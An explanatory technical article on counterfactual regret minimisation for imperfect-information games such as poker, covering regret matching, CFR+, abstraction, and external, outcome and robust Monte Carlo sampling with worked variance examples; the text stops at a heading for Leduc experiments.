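# Deep CFR and Double Neural CFR: how neural counterfactual regret minimisation samples games and why it needs a game model

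## Games with hidden information and how CFR solves them

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is a family of algorithms that compute strong strategies for games in which players cannot see everything. Poker is the standard test. A CFR program plays a game against itself many times, keeps a running score of how much better each alternative action would have done, and shifts its play towards the actions with the highest scores. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced the method in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. Over the next decade, most strong poker programs came to rely on it, including Libratus, which beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017.

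The original CFR algorithm keeps a table with entries for every decision that could come up in the game, and in large games that table is too big for any computer to store. In 2018 and 2019, two groups replaced the table with neural networks. Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2019) introduced Deep CFR in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, and Hui Li and colleagues introduced Double Neural CFR. Both methods imitate the tabular algorithm, so readers need to understand the table before most of the difficult parts make sense.

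### A poker hand as a tree

Kuhn poker is a toy game with a three-card deck of a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts one chip in the pot and draws one card, and the third card stays hidden. Player 1 either checks (bets nothing) or bets one chip. After a check, player 2 may check or bet. A player who faces a bet either calls by matching it or folds and gives up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

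Every way the hand can go is a path through a tree. A *history*, written $h$, is the full record of the game up to some point, including hidden cards. For example, "player 1 has the queen, player 2 has the jack, player 1 checked, player 2 bet" is one history. Players choose some branches, and chance determines the others by dealing cards with known probabilities. Each complete path ends in a terminal history $z$ with a payoff $u_p(z)$ for each player $p$. The games here are all zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. Game theorists call a game written out as a tree an *extensive-form game*.

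When player 1 holds the queen, has checked and faces a bet, player 2 holds either the jack or the king. Two histories are therefore possible, and player 1 cannot tell them apart. Together they form an *information set*, or *infoset*, written $I$. Player 1 must follow the same strategy in both, because a rule that called against the jack and folded to the king would require knowing player 2's card. Kuhn poker has 12 infosets. CFR's guarantees assume *perfect recall*, meaning that players never forget what they have seen or done.

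A *strategy* $\sigma$ assigns a probability $\sigma(I,a)$ to each action $a$ at each infoset $I$. The *reach probability* $\pi^\sigma(h)$ of a history $h$ is the product of all the probabilities along the path to it. It is the product of two factors, $\pi_p^\sigma(h)$ from player $p$'s own choices and the *external reach* $\pi_{-p}^\sigma(h)$ from everyone else's, including chance. The external reach causes much of the trouble with sampling discussed later.

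A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also comes with a guarantee: on average it earns at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. *Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of this. It is the amount that a perfect opponent, playing a *best response*, could win against the strategy beyond what the same opponent could win against an equilibrium:

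$$e(\sigma_p) = u_p(\sigma_p^*, BR(\sigma_p^*)) - u_p(\sigma_p, BR(\sigma_p)).$$

Some papers add the two players' exploitabilities and others average them, so one paper's figure can be double another's for the same strategies. Brown and colleagues add them, while *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) averages them. The usual unit in poker is the *mbb/g*, a thousandth of a big blind per game, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. A limit hold'em player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g.

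### Counterfactual value and regret

To improve a strategy, CFR needs to know at each infoset how well each action would have done. Its measure is the *counterfactual value*: player $p$'s expected payoff from the infoset, weighted by the external reach,

$$v^\sigma(I) = \sum_{z \in Z_I} \pi_{-p}^\sigma(z[I])\, \pi^\sigma(z[I] \to z)\, u_p(z).$$

Here $Z_I$ is the set of terminal histories that pass through $I$, $z[I]$ is the point where $z$ passes through $I$, and $\pi^\sigma(z[I] \to z)$ is the probability of reaching $z$ from that point. The value $v^\sigma(I,a)$ is defined the same way, except that the player always takes action $a$ at $I$.

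In the queen example, suppose player 2 currently bets every king and half the jacks. Each deal has probability 1/6, so the external reach is 1/12 for the jack history and 1/6 for the king history, for a total of 1/4. Folding loses one chip in both cases, so its counterfactual value is −1/4. Calling wins two chips from the jack and loses two to the king, so its counterfactual value is 2/12 − 2/6 = −1/6. If player 1 currently calls half the time, the infoset's value is the average of the two, −5/24.

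The *instantaneous regret* of an action on iteration $t$ is what it would have earned beyond the strategy played,

$$r^t(I,a) = v^{\sigma^t}(I,a) - v^{\sigma^t}(I),$$

so calling has a regret of +1/24 and folding −1/24. Player 2 is bluffing too much, and player 1 should call more. Dividing by the external reach of 1/4 gives the *advantage*, here 1/6 of a chip for calling. That is the gain a player would see on actually arriving at this decision, and Xu and colleagues state the relation in general: regret equals advantage times external reach.

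This calculation leaves out Player 1's own probability of checking the queen. If it were included, a player who almost never checked the queen would collect almost no regret at this infoset and never learn to play it well, and so would never find out that checking the queen might be a good idea. Leaving it out weights each infoset by how often it would come up if the player tried to reach it, which is why the method is called "counterfactual".

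### Regret matching

CFR adds up the regrets over iterations into a *cumulative regret* $R^T(I,a) = \sum_{t=1}^T r^t(I,a)$ and sets the next strategy by *regret matching*, which plays each action in proportion to its positive cumulative regret:

$$\sigma^{T+1}(I,a) = \frac{\max(R^T(I,a),0)}{\sum_{a'} \max(R^T(I,a'),0)}.$$

If no action has positive regret, the original algorithm plays all of them with equal probability.

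For example, an infoset might have three actions with cumulative regrets of 6, 2 and −4. The positive regrets sum to 8, so the next strategy plays the actions with probabilities 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If the next pass through the tree gives the actions counterfactual values of 1, 5 and 0, the strategy's value is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. Subtracting 2 from each action's value gives instantaneous regrets of −1, +3 and −2. The cumulative regrets become 5, 5 and −6, so the following strategy plays the first two actions with probability 0.5 each.

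CFR starts from uniform play and applies this update at every infoset in each iteration. On each iteration, it traverses the entire game tree, carries payoffs up from the terminal histories to compute every counterfactual value, then updates every regret and recomputes every strategy.

### Why local updates find an equilibrium

Nothing so far guarantees that fixing each infoset separately fixes the game as a whole. The guarantee comes from comparing the play so far with any single fixed strategy $\sigma'$ that player $p$ might have used on all $T$ iterations. Switching to $\sigma'$ changes the payoff only at the infosets that $\sigma'$ visits, and the gain splits exactly among them:

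$$\sum_{t=1}^T \left[u_p(\sigma', \sigma_{-p}^t) - u_p(\sigma^t)\right] = \sum_{I} \pi_p^{\sigma'}(I) \sum_a \sigma'(I,a)\, R^T(I,a).$$

The sum on the right runs over player $p$'s infosets. With the best choice of $\sigma'$, the left side equals the player's *total regret*, $R_p^T$. Each own reach $\pi_p^{\sigma'}(I)$ lies between 0 and 1, so no infoset can add more than its largest positive cumulative regret. Total regret is therefore at most the sum of these local regrets, which is the central theorem of Zinkevich and colleagues. An algorithm that drives the average regret to zero at each infoset also drives the average total regret to zero.

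Regret matching does this at a known speed. After $T$ iterations the regret at one infoset is at most $\Delta\sqrt{|A|}\sqrt{T}$, where $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs and $|A|$ the number of actions. Adding up the infosets and dividing by $T$ gives an average total regret of at most

$$\frac{R_p^T}{T} \le \frac{\Delta\, |\mathcal{I}_p| \sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt{T}},$$

with $|\mathcal{I}_p|$ the number of player $p$'s infosets. This is the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate: halving the bound takes four times as many iterations. Real runs do better. At a fixed accuracy, the formula lets the number of iterations grow with the square of the number of infosets, whereas Zinkevich and colleagues saw roughly linear growth across simplified poker games of different sizes.

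If both players have small average regret, their *average* strategies are hard to exploit. Let $\bar u$ be player 1's average payoff over the run, and suppose each player's average regret is at most $\epsilon$. Then no fixed strategy could have earned player 1 more than $\bar u + \epsilon$ per iteration against player 2's sequence of strategies. A fixed strategy earns the same on average against that sequence as it does against player 2's average strategy, so player 1 can earn at most $\bar u + \epsilon$ against the average strategy too. By the same reasoning, player 2 can earn at most $-\bar u + \epsilon$ against player 1's average strategy. The two limits add up to $2\epsilon$, so the average strategies have a total exploitability of at most $2\epsilon$.

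The average has to weight each iteration by the player's own reach:

$$\bar\sigma_p^T(I,a) = \frac{\sum_t \pi_p^{\sigma^t}(I)\, \sigma^t(I,a)}{\sum_t \pi_p^{\sigma^t}(I)}.$$

If a player reached an infoset with probability 1 on one iteration and always called there, then reached it with probability 0.1 on the next and always folded, the average strategy calls there 1/1.1 of the time, about 91%. A plain average would give 50%, because it ignores how much more likely the player was to reach the infoset on the first iteration.

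The argument gives no such limit for the last strategy, which can keep cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors when each player keeps shifting towards the move that beats the other's latest strategy. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*, ran regret matching+, a close variant, on a 3 × 3 game with a single equilibrium and payoffs between −4 and 3. After 100,000 iterations, the current strategies were still exploitable by about 0.1. They also cite poker runs in which the last strategy did better than the average, and *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) proves that the last strategy converges for a newer variant on every zero-sum matrix game, meaning a one-shot game written as a payoff table. For standard CFR on game trees, though, the guarantee covers only the average, so a solver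 has to store it or recover it some other way. This is awkward with neural networks because averaging two networks' weights does not average their outputs.

### CFR+ and Linear CFR

Two variants of CFR recur in the neural work. CFR+, from *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (Tammelin, 2014), resets every negative cumulative regret to zero after each iteration and weights iteration $t$ by $t$ in the average strategy. In the example above, the third action's regret would be 0 instead of −6, so one good result would give the action a positive probability again. Linear CFR, from *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018), weights iteration $t$ by $t$ in both the regrets and the average strategy, so early mistakes count for less over time.

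Brown and Sandholm show why it helps to give early regrets less weight, using a choice between payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. Uniform play on the first iteration gives the first two actions regrets of 333,333 and 333,334, and later iterations can separate them by only about one unit at a time. CFR+ needs 471,407 iterations to settle on the best action, while Linear CFR needs 970. Both variants still have a worst-case convergence rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the gains are practical.

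Most implementations also alternate, updating one player's regrets and then letting the other respond to the new strategy. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, report that this speeds up CFR by one to two orders of magnitude, for reasons that are largely unexplained. The usual explanation is that alternation amounts to predicting the opponent's next move, but the standard forms of this explanation did not reproduce the speed-up in their tests.

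### What the tree and the table cost

Each iteration above traverses the whole game tree, and CFR stores two numbers for every pair of infoset and action, one for the cumulative regret and one for the average strategy. The time per iteration and the memory both grow with the size of the game.

Four poker games are the usual benchmarks. Leduc poker is a toy game with six cards and two betting rounds. In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, and up to five shared cards are dealt in stages over four betting rounds. The limit version fixes the bet sizes, while the no-limit version allows any whole-dollar bet from a set minimum up to everything the player has. Flop hold'em is limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, calculated the exact sizes of limit and no-limit Texas hold'em.

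| Two-player game | Infosets | Memory for CFR's two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 288 | under 15 kilobytes |
| Flop hold'em | over 10⁹ | tens of gigabytes |
| Limit Texas hold'em | 3.19 × 10¹⁴ | 523 terabytes |
| No-limit Texas hold'em ($20,000 each, $100 big blind) | 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ | 1.1 × 10¹³⁸ yottabytes |

The memory figures for the two full-size games are calculated after merging hands that differ only by a swap of suits, which is lossless. A yottabyte is 10²⁴ bytes.

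Limit hold'em was just small enough to solve with complete passes through the game tree. In 2015 a CFR+ run essentially solved it, getting exploitability below 1 mbb/g after 1,579 passes of about an hour each on a cluster of 200 machines, with the tables heavily compressed to about 11 terabytes. Better engineering has since extended the reach of complete passes. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) rewrites CFR as linear algebra for graphics processors, making it up to four orders of magnitude faster than the CPU versions in OpenSpiel, a widely used library of games. *Solving Pasur Using GPU-Accelerated Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Baghal, 2025) fits complete trees of about a billion nodes for a Middle Eastern card game on a single graphics processor with 10 gigabytes of memory. These gains are still far too small for a game with a size on the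 order of 10¹⁶¹. Sampling only part of the tree on each iteration (Monte Carlo CFR) reduces the computation per iteration, but the table stays as large as before.

### Shrinking the game by hand

Before neural networks, the usual way to deal with a table that was too large was *abstraction*, which means building a smaller game that resembles the real one, solving it with CFR, and playing the resulting strategy in the real game. *Action abstraction* drops most bet sizes. In Johanson's example, a player with $20,000 treats bets of $99 and $101 as a bet of $100. *Information abstraction* groups similar hands into *buckets* and gives each bucket a single strategy.

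Zinkevich and colleagues sorted limit hold'em hands by the expected square of their chance of winning, which favours hands whose chance of winning could still change. They divided the hands into ten buckets in the first betting round, split each of these into ten more in the second, and continued this way through all four rounds. This reduced the game from 3.19 × 10¹⁴ infosets to 5.73 × 10⁷. Two billion iterations, each with a single random deal of the cards, took under 14 days on four processors and produced a strategy exploitable by 2.2 mbb/g. That figure covers only opponents confined to the same buckets, because it was not yet feasible to compute how much an unrestricted opponent could win. The evidence from the full game was indirect. The ten-bucket program beat the five-bucket one by 20 mbb/g, and an eight-bucket version beat all four programs it played from the 2006 computer poker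 competition.

Libratus and its multi-player successor Pluribus both relied on information abstraction, according to *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026). A player must use the same strategy for every hand in a group, so, as *Abstraction Agent* (2026) points out, a poor grouping raises exploitability in the full game, and more CFR iterations on the small game cannot repair that. For example, when the shared cards are 7♥ 9♥ Q♥ 3♦ K♣, a player with A♥ 2♠ has a weak hand by the usual measures, but holding the ace of hearts means the opponent cannot have the strongest flush, so it is a good hand to bluff with. Grouping hands by their chance of winning mixes it with hopeless hands. Many abstractions also discard what happened in earlier rounds, and the experiments in *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) show that restoring this history improves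 them.

The measures are also specific to poker. Li and Huang (2026) tried several in *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, using the last betting round of a hold'em variant with two separate boards and a split pot, where no single ranking of hands exists. Grouping hands by rank into 200 buckets left the strategy exploitable by 1.7% of the pot. Exploitability was 0.04% of the pot when they grouped hands by expected payoff, taken from ten CFR iterations on the unabstracted game.

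That result also illustrates the circularity that Brown and colleagues criticise. Finding out which hands belong together takes some knowledge of how good players would play them, which is what the solver is meant to compute. Li and Huang avoid this problem by making ten complete passes over the full game. These passes take little compute when only the last betting round remains and each player has 1,081 possible hands, but even one is infeasible for no-limit hold'em from the first deal.

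## Outcome, external and robust sampling

Complete passes over the game tree are too slow for the largest games, so Monte Carlo CFR (MCCFR) updates regrets from a small random part of the tree. Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues introduced it in 2009, in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*. Zinkevich and colleagues had already used a limited version for poker, sampling a single random deal per iteration. Lanctot and colleagues extended sampling to the players' actions, in any game, and proved that the noisy updates still lead to an equilibrium.

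MCCFR's regrets would be wrong if it ignored the payoffs it skipped. It corrects for this with an *importance weight*, dividing each sampled payoff by the probability of sampling it. The sampling schemes differ mainly in which probabilities go into that denominator.

### The estimator

Take the set $Z$ of all terminal histories and cover it with *blocks* $Q_1, \dots, Q_r$, which may overlap. On each iteration, the algorithm draws one block, $Q_j$ with probability $q_j$, and looks only at the terminal histories inside it. The probability that it looks at a particular history $z$ is the total probability of the blocks that contain $z$:

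$$q(z) = \sum_{j:\, z \in Q_j} q_j.$$

Write $c(z)$ for the term that $z$ contributes to player $p$'s exact counterfactual value at an infoset $I$: the external reach of $z[I]$, times the probability of going on from there to $z$, times the payoff. The *sampled counterfactual value* is then

$$\tilde v(I \mid Q_j) = \sum_{z \in Z_I \cap Q_j} \frac{c(z)}{q(z)}.$$

This is the counterfactual value from plain CFR, except that the sum covers only histories in the block and each term is divided by $q(z)$. A history sampled on one iteration in ten therefore gets ten times the weight when it appears.

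To see that the estimate is right on average, weight each block's estimate by the block's probability and regroup the sum by terminal history:

$$\sum_j q_j\, \tilde v(I \mid Q_j) = \sum_{z \in Z_I} \frac{q(z)}{q(z)}\, c(z) = v^\sigma(I).$$

The blocks that contain $z$ have a total probability of $q(z)$, which cancels the denominator and leaves the exact counterfactual value. This requires $q(z) > 0$ for every history that could contribute, because no weight can make up for a history that is never sampled. Any choice of blocks that meets this condition works, so the method is a family of algorithms. A regret is the difference between two counterfactual values, so sampled regrets are also right on average. An infoset that the sampled block misses gets an estimate of zero, and the weights on the iterations that do reach it make up for that.

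If a single block contains every history, $q(z) = 1$ and the algorithm is plain CFR. If each block contains all the histories that share one deal of the cards, the algorithm is the older poker method. Smaller blocks make iterations faster but values noisier. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes this as a trade-off that every sampling scheme has to make.

### External sampling

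In external sampling, each pass updates the regrets of only one player, the *traverser*. The algorithm tries every action at the traverser's infosets and samples one action wherever the opponent or chance moves, using the opponent's current strategy or the chance probabilities. A block therefore consists of all the terminal histories that fit one fixed set of choices by the opponent and chance. The players swap roles after each pass.

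Some games, such as Goofspiel, where players bid secretly for prizes, hide actions as well as cards. In these games, one pass can reach the same opponent infoset by two routes, so the program has to store the action it sampled there and reuse it. This never happens in poker, because the betting is public.

The traverser's choices are not random here, so the probability of looking at $z$ is the product of everyone else's probabilities along it: $q(z) = \pi_{-p}^\sigma(z)$. Putting this into the estimator and splitting the remaining path into the traverser's part and the others' part gives

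$$\frac{\pi_{-p}^\sigma(z[I])\; \pi_{-p}^\sigma(z[I] \to z)\; \pi_p^\sigma(z[I] \to z)}{\pi_{-p}^\sigma(z)} = \pi_p^\sigma(z[I] \to z).$$

The opponents' and chance's probabilities all cancel, leaving an expected payoff under the traverser's own strategy, with no small number in the denominator. The sampled regret of an action is its expected payoff in the sampled part of the tree minus the strategy's expected payoff there.

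In the Kuhn poker example, external reach determines how often passes visit an infoset. Player 1 has checked the queen, faces a bet and calls half the time, while player 2 bets every king and half the jacks. With player 1 as traverser, a quarter of all passes reach this infoset. In a third of those visits player 2 holds the jack, so calling wins two chips, folding loses one and the strategy averages +0.5, which gives calling a sampled advantage of +1.5. In the other two thirds player 2 holds the king, so calling loses two chips, the strategy averages −1.5 and the sampled advantage is −0.5. The average over the visits is 1/6, the advantage of calling. The average over all passes is 1/24, the regret, since the three quarters that never reach the infoset count as zero.

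External sampling records an unweighted advantage on each visit, and the external reach affects only how often those visits happen. Deep CFR trains its network on these records. Brown and colleagues chose external sampling for its simplicity and strong performance. The records are still noisy. For example, the record for calling with the queen is either +1.5 or −0.5, depending on a card that player 1 cannot see.

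### Outcome sampling

Outcome sampling uses the smallest possible block, a single terminal history. The algorithm plays one episode and updates only the infosets along it.

The traverser cannot simply follow the current strategy in these episodes. Regret matching gives probability zero to any action with negative regret while some other action has positive regret, and an action that the algorithm never samples can never recover. Implementations therefore use a separate sampling strategy $\xi$ for the traverser. Xu and colleagues use the common form, which picks a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise follows the current strategy:

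$$\xi_p(I,a) = \frac{\epsilon}{|A(I)|} + (1-\epsilon)\,\sigma_p(I,a).$$

The opponent keeps to its current strategy. The probability of playing the episode $z$ is then $q(z) = \pi_p^\xi(z)\, \pi_{-p}^\sigma(z)$. The opponents' and chance's probabilities cancel as before, and for an infoset on the path the estimator becomes

$$\tilde v(I) = \frac{\pi_p^\sigma(z[I] \to z)}{\pi_p^\xi(z)}\, u_p(z).$$

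The denominator contains the traverser's sampling probabilities for the whole episode, but the numerator covers only the decisions from $I$ onwards, so the weight can be very large at a late infoset that the traverser rarely plays towards. For the action taken at $I$, the numerator also omits the factor $\sigma(I,a)$, which makes that action's estimate larger still. Every other action at $I$ gets a value of zero.

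An episode of outcome sampling takes very little computation, and the learner does not need to know the opponent's probabilities because they cancel out. According to *ESCHER* (2022), outcome sampling is the only MCCFR variant that can learn purely from playing the game, because external sampling has to return to the same point to try the traverser's other actions.

### One infoset worked through

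Suppose the traverser makes a single decision, with the opponent's card and replies already drawn. Folding loses 1, calling wins 2 and raising wins 4. The current strategy folds with probability 0.2, calls with probability 0.5 and raises with probability 0.3, so its expected value is −0.2 + 1 + 1.2 = 2.

External sampling looks up all three payoffs and subtracts 2 from each. It records advantages of −3, 0 and 2 on every pass.

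Outcome sampling takes one action. Assume for now that it follows the current strategy without exploration. If it raises, the estimated value of raising is 4/0.3 = 13.33, and the estimated values of the other two actions are zero. The strategy's estimated value is 0.3 × 13.33 = 4, so the estimated advantage of raising is 9.33. If it calls, the estimated value of raising is zero and the strategy's is 2, so the estimated advantage of raising is −2. If it folds, the strategy's estimated value is −1, so the estimated advantage of raising is +1.

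| Action the episode took | Probability | Estimate for folding | Estimate for calling | Estimate for raising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 0.2 | −4 | 1 | 1 |
| Call | 0.5 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Raise | 0.3 | −4 | −4 | 9.33 |
| Average | | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| Variance | | 1 | 7 | 24.3 |

The averages match external sampling exactly. For raising, 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) + 0.3 × 9.33 = 2. But a single episode gives 1, −2 or 9.33, with a standard deviation of almost 5. Starting from zero regret, regret matching would switch entirely to raising after one external-sampling pass. After one outcome-sampling episode, it would have a 50% chance of switching entirely to calling, which gains nothing over the current strategy.

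Outcome sampling must average about 97 episodes to bring the standard error of its estimate for raising down to half a chip, while external sampling gets the exact answer from three payoffs. This example favours external sampling because it holds the opponent's card fixed. In a real game, both schemes also have the noise shown in the queen example, and outcome sampling multiplies that noise by its weights.

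### How much the noise costs

Lanctot and colleagues proved that external sampling needs only a constant factor more iterations than full passes. In the form that Brown and colleagues quote, the average total regret satisfies, with probability at least $1-\rho$,

$$\frac{R_p^T}{T} \le \left(1 + \frac{\sqrt 2}{\sqrt\rho}\right) \frac{\Delta\, |\mathcal{I}_p| \sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

This is the bound for plain CFR multiplied by the bracket, which is about 7.3 at 95% confidence. Because the bound falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the same guarantee takes about 54 times as many iterations as plain CFR, however large the game is. Lanctot and colleagues use a smaller constant in place of $|\mathcal{I}_p|$, which lies between $\sqrt{|\mathcal{I}_p|}$ and $|\mathcal{I}_p|$ depending on the structure of the game.

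Each of those iterations takes much less computation. If the two players make about equally many decisions, a pass that branches only at the traverser's decisions visits roughly the square root of the number of histories. In a game with 100 million histories, that is about 10,000 per pass, so 54 passes visit around half a million histories, while one complete pass visits 100 million.

The bound for outcome sampling has an extra factor of $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the smallest probability with which the algorithm samples any relevant terminal history. *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) points out that this factor grows exponentially with the length of the game. The number of iterations grows with the square of the factor. With a billion terminal histories, $\delta$ can be at most one in a billion, so the bound allows for at least 10¹⁸ times as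 many iterations. Each episode takes about a billionth of the computation of a complete pass, so the bound on total computation is still about a billion times higher for outcome sampling.

It did much better in the experiments. Lanctot and colleagues compared the methods on four games with 22 to 98 million histories each. One-card poker is Kuhn poker with a deck of 500 cards. In latent tic-tac-toe, each move stays hidden until the opponent has replied. In Princess and Monster, a monster chases a princess on a three-by-three grid, and neither can see the other. The times are averages per iteration.

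| Game | Histories | Plain CFR | External sampling | Outcome sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-card poker | 22.4 million | 28 s | 99 µs | 46 µs |
| Goofspiel, 7 cards | 98.3 million | 110 s | 150 ms | 150 µs |
| Latent tic-tac-toe | 70.4 million | 38 s | 70 ms | 62 µs |
| Princess and Monster | 91.8 million | 120 s | 28 ms | 85 µs |

An iteration takes far more computation in some of these algorithms than in others, so the researchers plotted exploitability against the number of tree nodes each algorithm visited. In Goofspiel, both sampling methods brought the players' total exploitability below 0.5 within a few million nodes, while plain CFR needed 2.5 billion. External sampling beat plain CFR in all four games, though only narrowly in latent tic-tac-toe. Outcome sampling did better than external sampling in Goofspiel but worse than plain CFR in latent tic-tac-toe. The researchers could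 not say which features of a game favour which method.

The result in latent tic-tac-toe was close partly because plain CFR can prune, skipping any part of the tree that the opponent's current strategy never enters. CFR's first iteration visited 142 million nodes, but some later ones visited as few as 5 million because both players had quickly stopped playing bad moves.

An exploration rate of $\epsilon = 0.6$ worked well for outcome sampling in all four games. The bound is tightest when $\delta$ is as large as possible, which means sampling as evenly as possible, but some bias towards the moves that the players actually make helped.

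### Robust sampling

*Double Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2018), the preprint that introduced Double Neural CFR, proposed *robust sampling*, a compromise between trying one of the traverser's actions and trying all of them. At each of the traverser's infosets, it picks $k$ different actions uniformly at random and follows all of them. If an infoset has $k$ actions or fewer, it follows every action. For the opponent and chance, it samples one action, as the other schemes do.

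The chance of following any given action at an infoset is $\min(k, |A|)/|A|$, whatever the current strategy is. The opponents' probabilities cancel once more, and the weight on a terminal history is the product over the traverser's decisions along it:

$$w(z) = \prod_{I'} \frac{|A(I')|}{\min(k, |A(I')|)}.$$

If $k$ is at least the largest number of actions at any infoset, every factor is 1 and the scheme is external sampling. If $k = 1$ and the traverser draws from its current strategy instead of uniformly, the scheme is outcome sampling. The default version with $k = 1$ draws uniformly, which amounts to outcome sampling with $\epsilon = 1$, where the traverser always explores.

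At the infoset above, robust sampling with $k = 1$ multiplies the sampled payoff by 3. With $k = 2$, there are three equally likely pairs of actions, and the weight is 1.5. The estimate for raising again averages 2, with values of −1.2 if the pair excludes raising, 4.5 if it contains raising and folding, and 2.7 if it contains raising and calling.

| Scheme | Payoffs per visit | Variance of the estimate for raising |
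|---|---|---|
| Outcome sampling, current strategy | 1 | 24.3 |
| Outcome sampling, $\epsilon = 0.6$ | 1 | 23.1 |
| Robust sampling, $k = 1$ | 1 | 22.6 |
| Robust sampling, $k = 2$ | 2 | 5.7 |
| External sampling ($k = 3$) | 3 | 0 |

An implementation of these schemes has to subtract the strategy's estimated value for every action, including those left out of the sample. The formula that Lanctot and colleagues give for external sampling omits the payoffs of the other actions, and the pseudocode in the preprint by Li and colleagues leaves the regrets of unsampled actions at zero, although the formula in its appendix is correct. At this infoset, Lanctot and colleagues' formula gives advantages of −0.8, 1 and 2.8, and the pseudocode with $k = 1$ gives the same numbers on average. Calling would then look worth playing, although it gains nothing.

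### Does a constant weight mean low variance?

Li and colleagues justify the uniform draw by arguing that the weight no longer depends on the strategy, so it is constant within each iteration and therefore has low variance. The weight is constant among histories in which the traverser faces the same numbers of choices, but it still differs between histories in poker, because a player who folds at once has made fewer decisions than one who stays to the end. Even where the weight is constant, the regrets can have high variance, because they depend on both the weighted payoffs of the sampled histories and the zeros for the histories outside the sample, and the weight can be large.

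If the traverser makes three decisions with four actions each, and the opponent's and chance's choices are fixed, the traverser has 4³ = 64 possible sequences of actions. A sequence with payoff $u$ that appears in the sample with probability $1/w$ contributes $wu$ if it is sampled and 0 otherwise. Its contribution has mean $u$ and variance $(w-1)u^2$.

| Scheme | Sequences followed | Weight on each | Variance of one sequence's contribution | Traverser's infosets visited |
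|---|---|---|---|---|
| External sampling | 64 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Robust sampling, $k = 2$ | 8 | 8 | $7u^2$ | 7 |
| Robust sampling, $k = 1$ | 1 | 64 | $63u^2$ | 3 |

All three weights are constant, and the variance runs from nothing to 63 times the squared payoff.

The uniform draw protects against very large weights. If the current strategy plays each action of a sequence with probability 0.1, outcome sampling without exploration gives that sequence a weight of 1,000, while robust sampling never goes above 64. However, robust sampling gives higher weights to sequences that the strategy is likely to play. A sequence whose actions each have probability 0.9 has a weight of 1.4 under outcome sampling and 64 under robust sampling with $k = 1$.

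Whether the uniform draw raises or lowers variance depends on the strategy and the action. If the strategy in the three-action example were 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, changing from outcome sampling to the uniform draw would cut the variance of the estimate for calling from 83.9 to 47.0, but raise the variance of the estimate for folding from 11.0 to 20.0. Lanctot and colleagues concluded that some bias towards likely moves helps, which also counts against the uniform draw being best.

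Gibson, Lanctot and colleagues examined the source of the noise in *Generalized Sampling and Variance in Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2012). They proved a bound on regret that grows with the variance of the estimates, so of two unbiased estimators with the same range, the less variable one has the better guarantee. They traced the variance to MCCFR's practice of assigning zero value to actions outside the sample, which adds the most variance when an action is actually worth a lot.

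Their remedy was *probing*. For each action left out of the sample, the algorithm plays one episode from after that action with the current strategies and uses the result in place of the zero. Probing doesn't change which actions are sampled. They compared standard MCCFR with and without probing at the root of six-card Goofspiel, using the same sampling scheme and 1,000 traversals of each on every test iteration. The average variance was 0.295 without probing and 0.133 with it. In full runs, probing ended with exploitability 31% lower in seven-card Goofspiel, 10% lower in the dice game Bluff and 18% lower in limit hold'em with a ten-bucket abstraction, although the difference in Bluff was not statistically significant. Later methods replace the zeros with a learned estimate, called a baseline.

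This explains much better why a larger $k$ helps, since following more actions leaves fewer zeros. The conference version of the Double Neural CFR paper (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) no longer claims that the constant weight has low variance. It claims only that robust sampling with $k = 1$ converges more efficiently than outcome sampling in many settings, which experiments can test.

### Mini-batches

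The ordinary way to reduce noise is to average more samples. Li and colleagues draw $b$ independent blocks on each iteration, compute the sampled counterfactual values from each, and update the regrets with the mean:

$$\tilde v(I \mid b) = \frac{1}{b} \sum_{j=1}^{b} \tilde v(I \mid Q^j).$$

Each term is correct on average, so the mean is too, and its variance is the single-block variance divided by $b$. With 100 blocks, the variance for raising in the worked example falls from 24.3 to 0.24. The computation grows by a factor of $b$, but the blocks all use the same strategy and are independent, so separate processors can handle them in parallel.

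Mini-batches also make it practical to combine sampling with CFR+, the variant that resets negative cumulative regrets to zero. Neil Burch found in 2017 that sampled CFR+ converges more slowly than ordinary MCCFR when each iteration uses a single block, probably because resetting makes noisy regret estimates too high on average. In the outcome-sampling table, the regret estimates for calling are 1, 2 and −4, and their true average is zero. If the algorithm resets the −4 to zero after the first iteration, the average becomes 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.2. With a mini-batch of 100, the bias is only about 0.1. Li and colleagues report that with a suitable batch size, their sampled version of CFR+ converges faster than the version without the reset.

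Batches also change the comparison between values of $k$. In the example with 64 sequences, one external-sampling pass follows as many sequences as eight robust passes with $k = 2$, but the eight passes draw eight sets of cards and opponent's replies instead of one. If most of the noise comes from hidden cards, as it did with the queen in Kuhn poker, the extra draws may help more than covering all of the traverser's own actions.

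### The Leduc experiments

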